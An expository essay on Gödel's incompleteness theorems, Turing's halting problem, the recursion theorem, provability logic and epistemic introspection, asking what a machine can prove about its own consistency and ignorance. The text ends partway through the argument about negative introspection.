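# Can a self-aware machine know its own computational limits? Gödel, Turing and machine self-knowledge

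## The question and the theorems behind it

In June 1972, at a meeting on the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked whether there is anything paradoxical about a machine that "knows its own program completely". Hao Wang, a logician who often discussed the nature of the mind with Gödel, reported the question in *On physicalism and algorithmism* (1993). In *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, Horsten (2005) used it to open a survey of later work on such questions.

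Gödel had good reason to suspect a paradox, because in 1931 he had published two theorems about the limits of formal proof. The second is, roughly, that a consistent system of axioms containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Five years later Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. These results rule out some kinds of machine self-knowledge but not others, although people often treat them together as a general bar. Identifying which kinds they rule out requires the exact form of the theorems and careful use of the word "self-aware".

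### What "self-aware" can mean

A machine can store a description of itself, such as the full text of its program, as ordinary data. A backup server that stores a copy of its own software does this, but having the copy doesn't give the server much insight into itself.

A machine may also observe its own states as it runs, such as what its memory contains, which task is under way and whether it has found an answer yet. The computer scientist John McCarthy called what it learns this way introspective knowledge. McCarthy (1995) distinguished conscious information from other information by the system's ability to observe it and so gain further conscious knowledge about it. He expected robots to need this ability for ordinary tasks, and sketched fragments of a logical language in which a robot could represent facts about its own state of mind. When he wrote, no programs had much of this ability.

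Finally, "self-aware" may mean that there is felt experience, the redness of red or the hurt of a pain, which philosophers call qualia. McCarthy set this aside with the remark that if the advocates of qualia are right, robots will not need them to behave in any way that humans behave. The theorems of Gödel and Turing concern sentences, proofs and computations. Experience does not appear in them anywhere, so they bear directly only on holding a description of oneself and on observing one's own states. (The physicist Roger Penrose did connect Gödel's theorem with consciousness, an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* covers, but he needed further premises about minds and physics to do it.)

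### From a machine that prints to a formal system

Gödel's theorems are about systems of axioms, and his question was about a machine. Getting from one to the other takes a few definitions.

A Turing machine is Turing's idealisation of a program. It has a finite table of rules, an endless tape of squares, and a head that reads one square at a time. At each step the table determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. The machine halts when no rule applies. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which nobody has refuted, Turing machines can carry out every procedure that one would call mechanical. Because the table is finite, it can be written out in full as a text or a number, called the machine's code. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can take the code of any other machine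 and carry out its steps.

An ideal machine has unlimited time and memory. No physical computer has either, but the idealisation makes the negative results stronger, because a real machine cannot do anything that an ideal one cannot.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof, where a program can check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A program can therefore check whole proofs. It can also list every theorem of the system by going through all finite sequences of formulas, shortest first, and printing the last line of each one that passes the check. Logicians call a set recursively enumerable when some program can list its members in this way. Listing a set is weaker than deciding what belongs to it, because a sentence that has not appeared so far may appear later or never, and we can't tell which from the list. We can settle every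 case only if a second program lists everything the first one leaves out, so that we can run both and wait for the sentence to appear.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if it proves only truths. Every sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

Now take a machine that prints, one after another, the sentences of arithmetic that it knows. Suppose that it never takes a sentence back and that it eventually prints whatever follows logically from what it has printed. Its output is recursively enumerable by construction. This is not quite a formal system yet, because a formal system needs axioms that a program can recognise, and so far there is only a list on which they appear in some order. A lemma that William Craig published in 1953, which Horsten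 invokes at this point, closes the gap with a pretty trick. In place of the first sentence printed, take that sentence as it stands; in place of the second, take two copies of it joined by "and"; in place of the hundredth, a hundred copies. Each new sentence is equivalent to the old one. But now a program can recognise the axioms. Given a candidate, it runs the machine until the number of printed sentences equals the number of symbols in the candidate, and checks whether the candidate is one of the repetitions built from them. (A repetition of any later sentence would be too long to match.)

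So whatever is true of all formal systems is also true of the machine's output, whether the machine reached its sentences by deduction, trial and error or some other method. Sieg (2020) writes in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* that Gödel thought his theorems took their "most satisfactory form" when Turing machines are used to define a formal theory.

A machine that works alone can be treated as a fixed system even if it learns. If its program governs how it adopts new axioms, that one program still produces the whole list of what the machine will ever print. If new axioms arrive from outside, the list depends on both the machine and their source. Gödel objected that a fixed system is a poor picture of the human mind, which he described as "constantly developing".

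### The two incompleteness theorems

The first theorem applies if T is a formal system in the sense just given, is consistent, and contains a certain minimum of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, that minimum is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. T also meets the arithmetic condition if Q can be translated into T's vocabulary, as it can into that of set theory. Under these conditions, the language of T contains a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes.

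The conditions are necessary. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it leaves none undecided. Some consistent theories also leave no sentence undecided, because they contain too little arithmetic. Examples are the theory of the whole numbers with addition alone and Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers, even though Tarski's theory has both addition and multiplication.

The proof begins by giving every formula, and every finite sequence of formulas, a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. A program can check whether the number x codes a proof in T of the sentence coded by y, and Q proves each true case of this relation and refutes each false one. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of the formula for this relation gives the provability predicate, Prov(y), which expresses in T's language that the sentence coded by y has a proof in T.

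Next comes a way of building self-reference without any word for "this sentence". Take a formula with a gap for a number. It has a code number of its own, and one can put that very number in the gap. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results when one puts n into the gap of the formula coded by n. A program can compute d. Now consider the formula "the sentence with code d(x) has no proof in T", where x marks the gap. It too has a code; call it b. Put b in the gap, and the result is the sentence "the sentence with code d(b) has no proof in T". But d(b) is by definition the code of exactly this sentence. Call it G, and write ⌜G⌝ for its code. T then proves

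G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

Suppose T proves G. Then T also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), because the existence of that proof can be verified in T. By the equivalence, T also proves the negation of G, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it holds exactly if it has no proof in T.

Suppose instead that T proves the negation of G. Then T proves that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each number 0, 1, 2 and so on that it does not code one. T has proved a false existence claim without contradicting itself outright, so Gödel needed to assume slightly more than consistency to rule this case out. It is enough to assume that T is 1-consistent, which means that it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property". In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more elaborate sentence that T can neither prove nor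 disprove as long as T is consistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against taking literally the common claim that G "says of itself" that it is unprovable. T proves that G and the statement of G's unprovability have the same truth value, but not that they have the same meaning, and G is on its face a statement about numbers. Another common mistake is to call G unprovable without adding "in T". Anyone can add G to the axioms, and the enlarged system then proves it in one line. But the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, as does every consistent formal system that extends it.

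The second theorem concerns the sentence Con(T), which is ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝): there is no proof in T that zero equals one. Here T needs somewhat more arithmetic than Q, because it has to reproduce the reasoning above inside itself. The usual minimum is primitive recursive arithmetic, which adds a restricted form of mathematical induction. With that in hand, "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G" becomes a theorem of T, in the form

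Con(T) → G.

If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G. By the first theorem, a consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T) either.

There is one more condition, and it is easy to miss. The provability predicate must reflect how proofs in T actually work; for instance, T must be able to show that whatever follows by one step from provable sentences is provable too. Rosser's construction shows what goes wrong otherwise. He counted a sentence as provable only if it has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller code number. For a consistent T this picks out exactly the same sentences as the ordinary predicate. Yet T easily proves that zero equals one is not provable in Rosser's sense, because T has a definite proof that zero does not equal one, and can check the finitely many smaller numbers. The theorem thus depends on how T describes its own proofs, which matters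 a good deal when the subject is self-knowledge. (Löb's theorem, of 1955, extends the restriction from consistency to trust in single sentences.)

The result is quite narrow when applied to the printing machine. If the machine is consistent and can prove enough arithmetic, it never prints one particular sentence, the Con(T) for its own output. Another system may well prove that sentence, just as set theory proves the consistency of ordinary arithmetic. Printing the sentence wouldn't show that the machine is consistent anyway, because an inconsistent machine prints every sentence, including this one.

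The theorem also gives the promised example of a system that is consistent but not sound. Because a consistent T does not prove Con(T), one can add the negation of Con(T) as an axiom without creating a contradiction. A machine that printed the theorems of this new system would be consistent, but it would print the false statement that the system is inconsistent.

### Why no program decides halting

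Turing's result takes less setup to prove. Suppose there were a program H that, given the code p of any program and any input x, always stopped and correctly answered whether p halts on x. We could then use H to build another program, D, which takes a code p and runs H to find out whether p halts when given p itself as input. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no.

D has a code, d, so we can run D on d. If it halts, H must have answered that it does not. If it runs forever, H must have answered that it halts. Either way H was wrong about D, so no such program as H exists.

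No program can decide whether each pair of program and input halts, but a program can list all the pairs that do. It runs every program on every input side by side, a few steps of each in turn, and prints each pair when its run stops, so the halting pairs are recursively enumerable. No program can also list all the pairs that never halt, because one could then decide any case by waiting for it to appear on one of the two lists.

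This gives a second proof of incompleteness, though it assumes soundness, which is a stronger assumption than Gödel's or Rosser's. An ideal machine that prints only truths cannot print every true sentence of the form "program p never halts on input x", because no program can list them all. If the machine prints everything provable in basic arithmetic, these are the only truths it misses about whether a particular program halts on a particular input, because any run that halts can be written out as a proof that it does.

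Turing ruled out a single method that works for all programs, but many methods work for large classes of them. For any one program and input, some program trivially prints the right answer, though we may have no way to tell which one.

### A program that has its own code

In both proofs something receives its own code number, and one could easily conclude that this causes the trouble. An older worry suggests the same conclusion. If a program contained a complete copy of its own text, that copy would have to contain another, and so on without end.

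The way out is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as material for the instruction to work on. In English:

Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this ends up with the line they started from. A program can reproduce its own text in two parts. The first part, A, only writes the text of the second part, B, on the tape. B then reads whatever text is on the tape and replaces it with instructions for writing that text, followed by the text itself. Because the tape holds B's text at that point, B produces the instructions for writing B's text, which are A, followed by B's text. Together these are the complete program. Programmers call this a quine, and people write them for fun in almost every programming language.

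Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, turns the trick into a general tool. Take any computable procedure F that uses two things, a code and an input. Then there is a program e which, on every input x, does exactly what F does when it has e's own code and x:

e(x) = F(e, x).

In other words, a programmer may include the step "obtain the code of this program" anywhere, and a program that carries it out will always exist. To prove the theorem, let s(p, y) be the code of the program obtained from p by fixing its first input as y. Let q be the program that, given y and x, computes s(y, y) and then runs F on s(y, y) and x. Now set e = s(q, q). On input x, e runs q on q and x, which computes s(q, q), which is e, and then runs F on e and x. The entry on *Recursive Functions* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theorem as a link between computation in general and self-reference.

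If H existed, Kleene's theorem would let us write a program that obtains its own code, applies H to find out whether it will halt, and then does the opposite. H would be wrong about this program. Programs can obtain their own code, as working quines show, so the contradiction must come from assuming that H exists.

That already answers part of what Gödel asked, since a machine can contain a complete copy of its own program without paradox. But knowing a program can also mean knowing what follows from it. From its own code, the machine can construct a small program that searches everything the machine will ever print and halts if it finds "0 = 1". For this machine, Con(T) amounts to the claim that the search never halts. The machine can therefore state exactly what its consistency would require, but if it is consistent, it will never print Con(T), even though its code determines whether the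 search halts.

A further question is whether a machine can know that a given code is its own, in the sense that the code lists exactly what it knows. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a machine that does, by giving up the machine's knowledge that whatever it knows is true.

### Three reasons for not having an answer

A machine may fail to answer a question for reasons unrelated to Gödel's or Turing's theorems, so it helps to distinguish the possible causes.

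A consistent machine whose theory T includes enough arithmetic can't prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, and no machine can decide, for every program, whether it halts. More time does not remove these limits. Adding an axiom may let the machine prove a particular statement it couldn't prove before, but the machine has to get that axiom from somewhere, and there will be other statements the enlarged system can't prove.

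A machine could work out other things in principle, but not in the time available. One example is whether a formula built from a hundred simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" is true under every assignment of true and false to those statements. A program can always settle this by checking every case, but there are 2^100 cases, about 1.3 × 10^30, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods settle many such formulas quickly, and faster hardware always helps a little. An ideal machine with unlimited time would not have this difficulty.

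A machine can also lack information. A robot in a windowless room does not know whether it is raining, and neither unlimited time nor stronger axioms of arithmetic would change that. McCarthy thought a robot would often have to conclude that the information in its memory cannot decide a question, and look for the answer outside its memory.

The remedies are different, so a machine that reports its limits well should be able to identify which kind it has reached. Missing facts can be easy to detect. If the memory is a plain table of weather reports, a program can look up today's date and find no entry. Telling "never" from "not yet" is much harder. Suppose a machine has checked a billion candidate proofs of some sentence and found none that works. A later one may work, or there may be no proof. A program that could always tell which is true would also decide whether the search for a proof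 ever halts. For a system with enough arithmetic, such a program would solve the halting problem in general.

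## What a system can prove about its own proofs

A consistent machine whose theory T contains enough arithmetic cannot prove Con(T), but it can prove many other things about its own proofs. For any sentence A, let □A stand for Prov(⌜A⌝), the arithmetical sentence stating that A has a proof in T. Let ⊥ stand for 0 = 1, so that Con(T) is ¬□⊥. We write "T ⊢ A" to say, from outside T, that T proves A, whereas □A is a sentence in T's own language that T may or may not prove.

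### Three conditions on the provability predicate

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof of Gödel's second theorem in 1939, using a rather awkward list of conditions on the provability predicate. In 1955 Martin Löb replaced their list with three simpler conditions. Their names and numbering vary, and the names below come from modal logic, the logic of operators such as "necessarily" and "it is provable that".

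Necessitation means that whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable:

if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.

This holds because T can check any given proof line by line.

Distribution means that T can prove that its theorems combine:

T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).

A proof of A followed by a proof of A → B becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line. T must be able to prove that this always works.

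Positive introspection means that T proves "if I prove A, then I prove that I prove A":

T ⊢ □A → □□A.

Here T proves a conditional for every sentence A, including those that have no proof, whereas necessitation applies only when T proves A. T therefore has to carry out the argument for necessitation internally. Smith (2009) sketches how in *Back to Basics*. Let S be any sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property". T proves S → □S for every such S, by induction on how S is built up. Since □A has this form, T proves □A → □□A. Robinson arithmetic is too weak for this argument because it has no induction. Peano arithmetic (PA), which adds induction for every formula to Robinson's axioms, has more than enough.

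The conditional A → □A, "if A is true, then A is provable in T", is a much stronger claim, and T does not prove it for every sentence. The Gödel sentence G, for which T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, is a counterexample. If T proved G → □G, it could derive both □G and ¬□G from G, and so would prove ¬G. A sound system does not prove ¬G, because G is true.

### Deriving Gödel's second theorem

With these conditions the derivation takes a few lines. T proves each of the following:

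1. G → ¬□G, by the choice of G.
2. □(G → ¬□G), by necessitation.
3. □G → □¬□G, by distribution.
4. □G → □□G, by positive introspection.
5. □G → □⊥, from lines 3 and 4. If both □G and its negation have proofs, combining them gives a proof of 0 = 1.
6. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, by turning line 5 round.

Line 6 is Con(T) → ¬□G, meaning that if T is consistent, it cannot prove G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent T.

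T therefore proves half of Gödel's first theorem about itself. If asked whether it can prove G, the machine can correctly answer "not if I am consistent" and give the full argument, but it cannot drop the condition. Somebody else with good reason to think the machine consistent can conclude that G has no proof in T.

### Löb's theorem

Con(T) is a claim about all of T's proofs at once. One might expect T to do better with a single sentence. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Surely T can at least prove "if I prove Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true"? According to Löb's theorem, it can do so only if it proves Goldbach's conjecture:

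if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

Löb found this while answering a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H. The answer isn't obvious, because H could be true and provable, or false and unprovable, without contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a proof of Löb's theorem that uses all three conditions. Assume that T proves □A → A. Gödel's method of building self-reference gives a sentence B, roughly "if I am provable, then A", for which T proves B ↔ (□B → A). T then proves:

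1. □B → □(□B → A), by necessitation and distribution.
2. □B → (□□B → □A), by distribution again.
3. □B → □□B, by positive introspection.
4. □B → □A, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □B → A, from line 4 and the assumption that T proves □A → A.
6. B, because line 5 is equivalent to B.
7. □B, by necessitation.
8. A, from lines 5 and 7.

Replacing "provable" with "true" throughout turns this argument into an old paradox. "If A is true, then A" holds for every A, so the same steps would prove any statement. With provability, the assumption is a substantive one, because a consistent T cannot prove "if A is provable, then A" for every A.

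This answers Henkin's question, because T proves □H → H and therefore proves H. Gödel's second theorem also follows. Con(T) can be written as □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proves Con(T), it also proves 0 = 1.

If T is sound, every conditional of the form □P → P is true, but T proves such a conditional only when it already proves P, and then the conditional adds nothing. *Feferman Interpretability* (2024) describes T as "aware" only in this trivial case that the provability of a sentence implies its truth. Raymond Smullyan, who turned many of these theorems into puzzles about reasoners and their beliefs, called a reasoner with this property modest.

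None of this means that the machine doubts its results. Once it has proved P, it asserts P. But it cannot promise in advance that a proof of P, should it find one, would be right. (One can add such promises as new axioms, called reflection principles, but the result is a stronger system, which cannot make the same promise about its own proofs.)

Löb's theorem also limits what the machine can prove about its reports on its own proofs. Whatever the machine proves, it can also prove that it has proved, and by positive introspection T proves □A → □□A for every A. The converse, □□A → □A, means "if I prove that I have a proof of A, then I do have one". By Löb's theorem applied to the sentence □A, T proves this converse only if it proves □A, which a sound T does only if it proves A. So if a sound machine has no proof of a sentence, it cannot show that a report of having proved it would be accurate.

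### The general laws of provability

Positive introspection holds whatever sentence A is, which makes it a general law about proofs in T. It is natural to ask for a complete list of such laws. The system GL, named after Gödel and Löb, provides one. Its formulas consist of letters p, q and so on, the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", the symbol ⊥, and □. Its axioms are all formulas that are true by propositional logic alone, together with everything of these two forms:

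□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

□(□A → A) → □A.

The lower axiom is Löb's theorem, stated inside the system. There are two rules: from A and A → B, infer B; and from A, infer □A. Positive introspection needs no axiom of its own, because it can be derived. Let C be "A and □A". If C is provable, so is A, so propositional logic and distribution give A → (□C → C). Hence □A implies □(□C → C). By Löb's axiom, this implies □C, which implies □□A.

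We turn a GL formula into a sentence of arithmetic by replacing each letter with an arithmetical sentence and reading □ as PA's provability predicate. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from it in this way. One direction is fairly easy, because PA proves every sentence that results from GL's axioms, and GL's rules preserve this property. For the other direction, Solovay had to show that whenever GL does not prove a formula, some choice of arithmetical sentences turns it into a sentence that PA does not prove.

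Solovay used an earlier result by Krister Segerberg about finite trees. Each tree is a finite set of points branching upwards from a root, with each letter marked true or false at each point. □A counts as true at a point if A is true at every point above it, however many steps up. In 1971 Segerberg proved that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every point of every such tree. So if GL does not prove a formula, the formula is false at the root of some tree, and Solovay found a way to imitate that tree with sentences of arithmetic.

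In a tree with one point, □⊥ is true at that point because there is no point above it where ⊥ could fail. So ¬□⊥ is false there and GL does not prove it, and by Solovay's theorem PA does not prove Con(PA). Now take a root with two points above it, with p true at one and false at the other. Neither □p nor □¬p is true at the root, so GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. By Solovay's theorem, there is therefore an arithmetical sentence for which PA does not prove "either this sentence or its negation is provable". PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence, because if it did either, then by necessitation it would also prove that the sentence or its negation is provable.

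Trees also make GL decidable, because a program can determine whether GL proves a given formula by searching trees of limited depth. No program can determine, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. A machine that reasons in PA can therefore have a method for deciding which of these laws it can prove about its own provability, even though it has no general method for deciding which sentences it can prove.

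GL applies well beyond PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1991 result by Dick de Jongh and others that covers every theory that has a modest amount of arithmetic and proves no false sentences of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property". This means that systems of very different strength share the same general laws, so one can learn little about a particular system from GL. The completeness is lost if the laws may also use "for all" and "there is" over numbers. In 1986 Valery Vardanyan showed that the laws PA can prove in this richer language are not recursively enumerable, so no machine could print all of them and nothing else.

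GL also leaves out laws that are true but that PA cannot prove, such as □A → A. Logics of knowledge usually take this law as an axiom, since nobody can know something false, but adding it to GL produces a contradiction. From □⊥ → ⊥ one gets □(□⊥ → ⊥), then □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and then ⊥. If PA is sound, everything it proves is true, so its provability does satisfy □A → A, but PA cannot prove this about itself.

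### "I am unprovable" without self-reference

Gödel's sentence G seems to owe its strangeness to self-reference. GL shows that one can do without the self-reference altogether. We are looking for a sentence X that is provably equivalent to ¬□X, and Con(T), which is ¬□⊥, turns out to be one. Löb's axiom, with ⊥ in place of A, gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ is the same as ¬□⊥. In the other direction, ⊥ implies everything, so a proof of ⊥ yields a proof of anything, and □⊥ → □¬□⊥. Negating both sides gives

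¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥.

So Con(T) is provably equivalent to the unprovability of Con(T), just as G is provably equivalent to the unprovability of G. Con(T) and G are also equivalent to each other. Line 6 of the derivation of Gödel's second theorem gave Con(T) → ¬□G, and so Con(T) → G. Conversely, G implies ¬□G, and if any sentence has no proof, T is consistent. (For the same reason, a consistent T can't prove that any given sentence is unprovable.) The self-referential sentence "I am unprovable" is thus provably equivalent in T to "T is consistent", which doesn't refer to itself.

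The left-to-right direction of the equivalence above is Con(T) → ¬□Con(T), which means that if T is consistent, T cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second theorem for T, and T itself proves it.

In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that self-reference can always be removed in this way if the sentence refers to itself only inside "it is provable that". Any two sentences that satisfy the same description are then provably equivalent. Henkin's "I am provable" is equivalent to 0 = 0. The helper sentence B in Löb's proof, "if I am provable, then A", is equivalent to □A → A, the assumption the proof began with.

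### Predicates that make consistency provable

These results assume the ordinary provability predicate. Rosser's predicate disregards a proof of a sentence if the sentence's negation has a proof with a smaller number. With this predicate, T can prove that ⊥ is unprovable. Other predicates also allow this, most obviously Andrzej Mostowski's, which counts something as a proof of a sentence only if it is not a proof of ⊥, and so makes ⊥ unprovable by definition.

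In 1960, Solomon Feferman defined a subtler predicate by leaving the rules of proof alone and changing the description of the axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) has infinitely many axioms, and it can prove the consistency of any finite collection of them. In Feferman's description, roughly, a sentence counts as an axiom only if it is one of PA's axioms and the axioms up to and including it in the numbering are consistent together. Since PA is consistent, every axiom passes this test, and the description picks out exactly PA's axioms. But PA can also prove that the axioms described this way never lead to a contradiction, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, and the last of these in the numbering would have failed the test.

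For a consistent system, all these predicates are true of exactly the same sentences as the ordinary provability predicate. But each must violate at least one of Löb's conditions, because Gödel's second theorem applies to any predicate that meets them all. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi 2019) sets out which conditions they violate. Rosser's predicate has many versions, depending on the order in which the proofs are numbered.

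| Predicate | Necessitation | Distribution | Positive introspection | Does PA prove that ⊥ is unprovable in this sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rosser's | yes | in some versions | in some versions, but never together with distribution | yes |
| Mostowski's | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Feferman's | yes | yes | no | yes |

Smith gives a good reason to think that a machine that proves one of these sentences does not thereby know that it is consistent. He defines a more even-handed relative of Rosser's predicate, under which a proof is "consistency-minded" if no smaller-numbered proof establishes the opposite. The idea is fairly natural, since mathematicians do check whether a new result fits what they already accept. A weak system of arithmetic can then prove that no sentence and its negation both have consistency-minded proofs, because if both have proofs,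 the smaller-numbered proof disqualifies the larger-numbered one. But this argument doesn't depend on the system's axioms. It works for any system, including an inconsistent one, so the result doesn't show whether the system at hand is consistent.

The machine also can't connect such a sentence to its ordinary proofs. Suppose T could prove that a sentence is provable in Rosser's sense exactly when it is provable in the ordinary sense. T already proves that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense, so it would also prove Con(T). So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that the two senses of provability agree, even though they do.

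One could reply by building a machine that actually makes Smith's check before it prints anything. It would never print both a sentence and its negation, and it could prove this about itself. Since the statement is true, it seems fair to call this self-knowledge. But the machine would lose distribution, the guarantee that if it prints A and A → B, it also prints B. If its axioms are inconsistent, it might print A, A → B and ¬B, each with a consistency-minded proof, and never print B. It would know that it never contradicts itself outright, but not that its conclusions are jointly consistent, which is what one usually wants from consistency.

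Distribution holds for Feferman's predicate, but the predicate has a different problem. His test for axioms requires a collection to be consistent, and confirming that means knowing that an endless search for a contradiction will find nothing. No machine recognises its axioms that way. The ordinary predicate describes a check that the machine can carry out, which is a good reason to prefer it for studying what a machine knows about its own proofs. The choice of predicate also affects the general laws. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) cites a proof by Kurahashi that PA's axioms have a description for which the general laws are just distribution and the two rules, without Löb's axiom.

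The logician Sergei Artemov objects to using the formula Con(PA) to express the consistency of PA. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), he argues that consistency was originally a property of each individual derivation in PA, namely that it does not contain ⊥. He proves this property directly and argues that the proof can be formalised in PA. Gödel's theorem shows only that PA doesn't prove the single formula Con(PA). According to his later paper, *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), nobody has given a mathematical justification for treating that formula as PA's way of expressing consistency.

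Artemov's version of consistency differs from Con(PA), and provability logic shows how. For every number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of ⊥, but it does not prove Con(PA), the general statement that no number does. PA can even prove that it has a proof for each n. To get from there to Con(PA), it would also need to assume that those proofs are correct, and Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving that kind of assumption. Artemov's version is still useful because it lets the machine take any finished derivation and show that it doesn't end in 0 = 1. Whether the machine then knows that it is consistent depends on which version "consistent" refers to. It needs the general statement if it has to say in advance that none of its future proofs will reach a contradiction.

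## Knowing that one does not know

A consistent machine that can do arithmetic can prove that 2 + 2 is not 5, but it cannot prove that it will never prove that 2 + 2 is 5. The second claim is about the machine's own proofs and implies that the machine is consistent, as does any claim that the machine cannot prove some sentence.

### Why a system cannot prove that it lacks a proof

Let T be a consistent system with enough arithmetic, and let A be any sentence in its language. T proves each of the following:

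1. ⊥ → A, because a contradiction implies everything.
2. □(⊥ → A), by necessitation.
3. □⊥ → □A, by distribution.
4. ¬□A → ¬□⊥, by turning line 3 round.

Line 4 means that if there is a sentence T cannot prove, T is consistent. If T also proved ¬□A, it would prove Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system does that. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in T. Boolos writes in *Godel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* that, unless mathematics is "a lot of bunk", "no claim of the form 'claim X can't be proved' can be proved".

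T can even prove this about itself, in the form

□¬□A → □A.

If T proves that it can't prove A, then by line 4 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, T is then inconsistent, so it also proves A. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) derives the second theorem as the special case where A is ⊥.

If T is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□A, because ¬□A implies Con(T). The form of the claim is not the obstacle. T can confirm □A by checking a single proof of A, whereas ¬□A means that none of infinitely many numbers codes such a proof. But T proves many statements about infinitely many numbers, for instance that x + y always equals y + x.

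A consistent machine that asserts only its own theorems can therefore never say outright "I cannot prove this". If such a machine did say so, it would be inconsistent, and would sooner or later assert the sentence it had claimed it could not prove. It can still say "if I am consistent, I cannot prove that 2 + 2 is 5". A stronger system may be able to drop the condition, as set theory does for Peano arithmetic (PA), but no program can list exactly the sentences that PA fails to prove. With that list and a list of PA's theorems, we could decide what PA proves and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

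### Three reports that sound alike

Suppose a machine searches for a proof of a sentence by checking every possible proof in order, and someone asks about its progress. It might give any of the answers below, which are easy to confuse in conversation.

| Report | What must be true | What justifies saying it | Can a consistent T prove it when it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have not found a proof" | The search so far has produced none | An accurate record of the search | Yes, given the record |
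| "I cannot find one within n steps" | The search produces none in its first n steps | Running those steps, or a shorter argument about how they will go | Yes, because the run is a finite computation |
| "I can never find one" | T has no proof of the sentence | An assumption, or a stronger system, from which T's consistency follows | No |

"I have not found a proof" needs very little mathematics, but it may stop being true a minute later. "I cannot find one within n steps" stays true for good, though checking it can be expensive. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about 10^39 strings of 30 symbols, and most interesting proofs are longer than that. (A machine can sometimes predict the result of a long search without running it.)

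If A has no proof, T can show for each number n that n steps of searching will not produce one. But as with Artemov's version of consistency, these separate results do not give T the general statement that no search will ever produce one, which is what "I can never find one" requires. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) relies on that version of consistency to argue that philosophers, following John von Neumann, have stretched Gödel's theorem into "an absolute barrier against self-verification", so the same limit applies to its argument.

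### Negative introspection

Ignorance about ordinary matters seems much easier to recognise. Bolander's *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003) gives examples of what an artificial agent might usefully believe about itself, such as "I do not know how to get from here to Skørping". An agent that notices this can ask for directions.

Logicians study such beliefs by adding a symbol K, read as "I know that", to a formal language. The usual laws are

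- distribution: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)
- factivity: Kφ → φ
- positive introspection: Kφ → KKφ
- negative introspection: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ

together with the rule that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Without negative introspection the system is S4; with it, S5. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) describes negative introspection as the most debatable of these laws, but also defends S5 as a useful idealisation in distributed computing and economics.

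The economists' version goes back to 1976, when Robert Aumann divided the possible states of the world into cells. An agent cannot tell apart the states within a cell, and it counts as knowing whatever is true throughout the cell it is in. For the robot in the windowless room, "rain" and "dry" are in the same cell, so it does not know that it is raining. This ignorance is itself true throughout the cell, so by definition the robot knows that it does not know. Negative introspection follows automatically because the agent is assumed to have surveyed every possibility, which a program can do when there are only a few.

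A machine that knows arithmetic can't always know that it doesn't know something. Suppose a machine prints everything it knows, and let Kφ mean that φ appears somewhere on the complete list, however late. Suppose also that everything it prints is true, that it prints all the theorems of PA, and that it has full negative introspection, so that whenever φ is missing from the list, ¬Kφ is on it. Then for every φ, either φ or ¬Kφ eventually appears, but never both, because ¬Kφ would be false if φ were on the list. We can therefore find out whether the machine knows φ by waiting to see which of the two appears.

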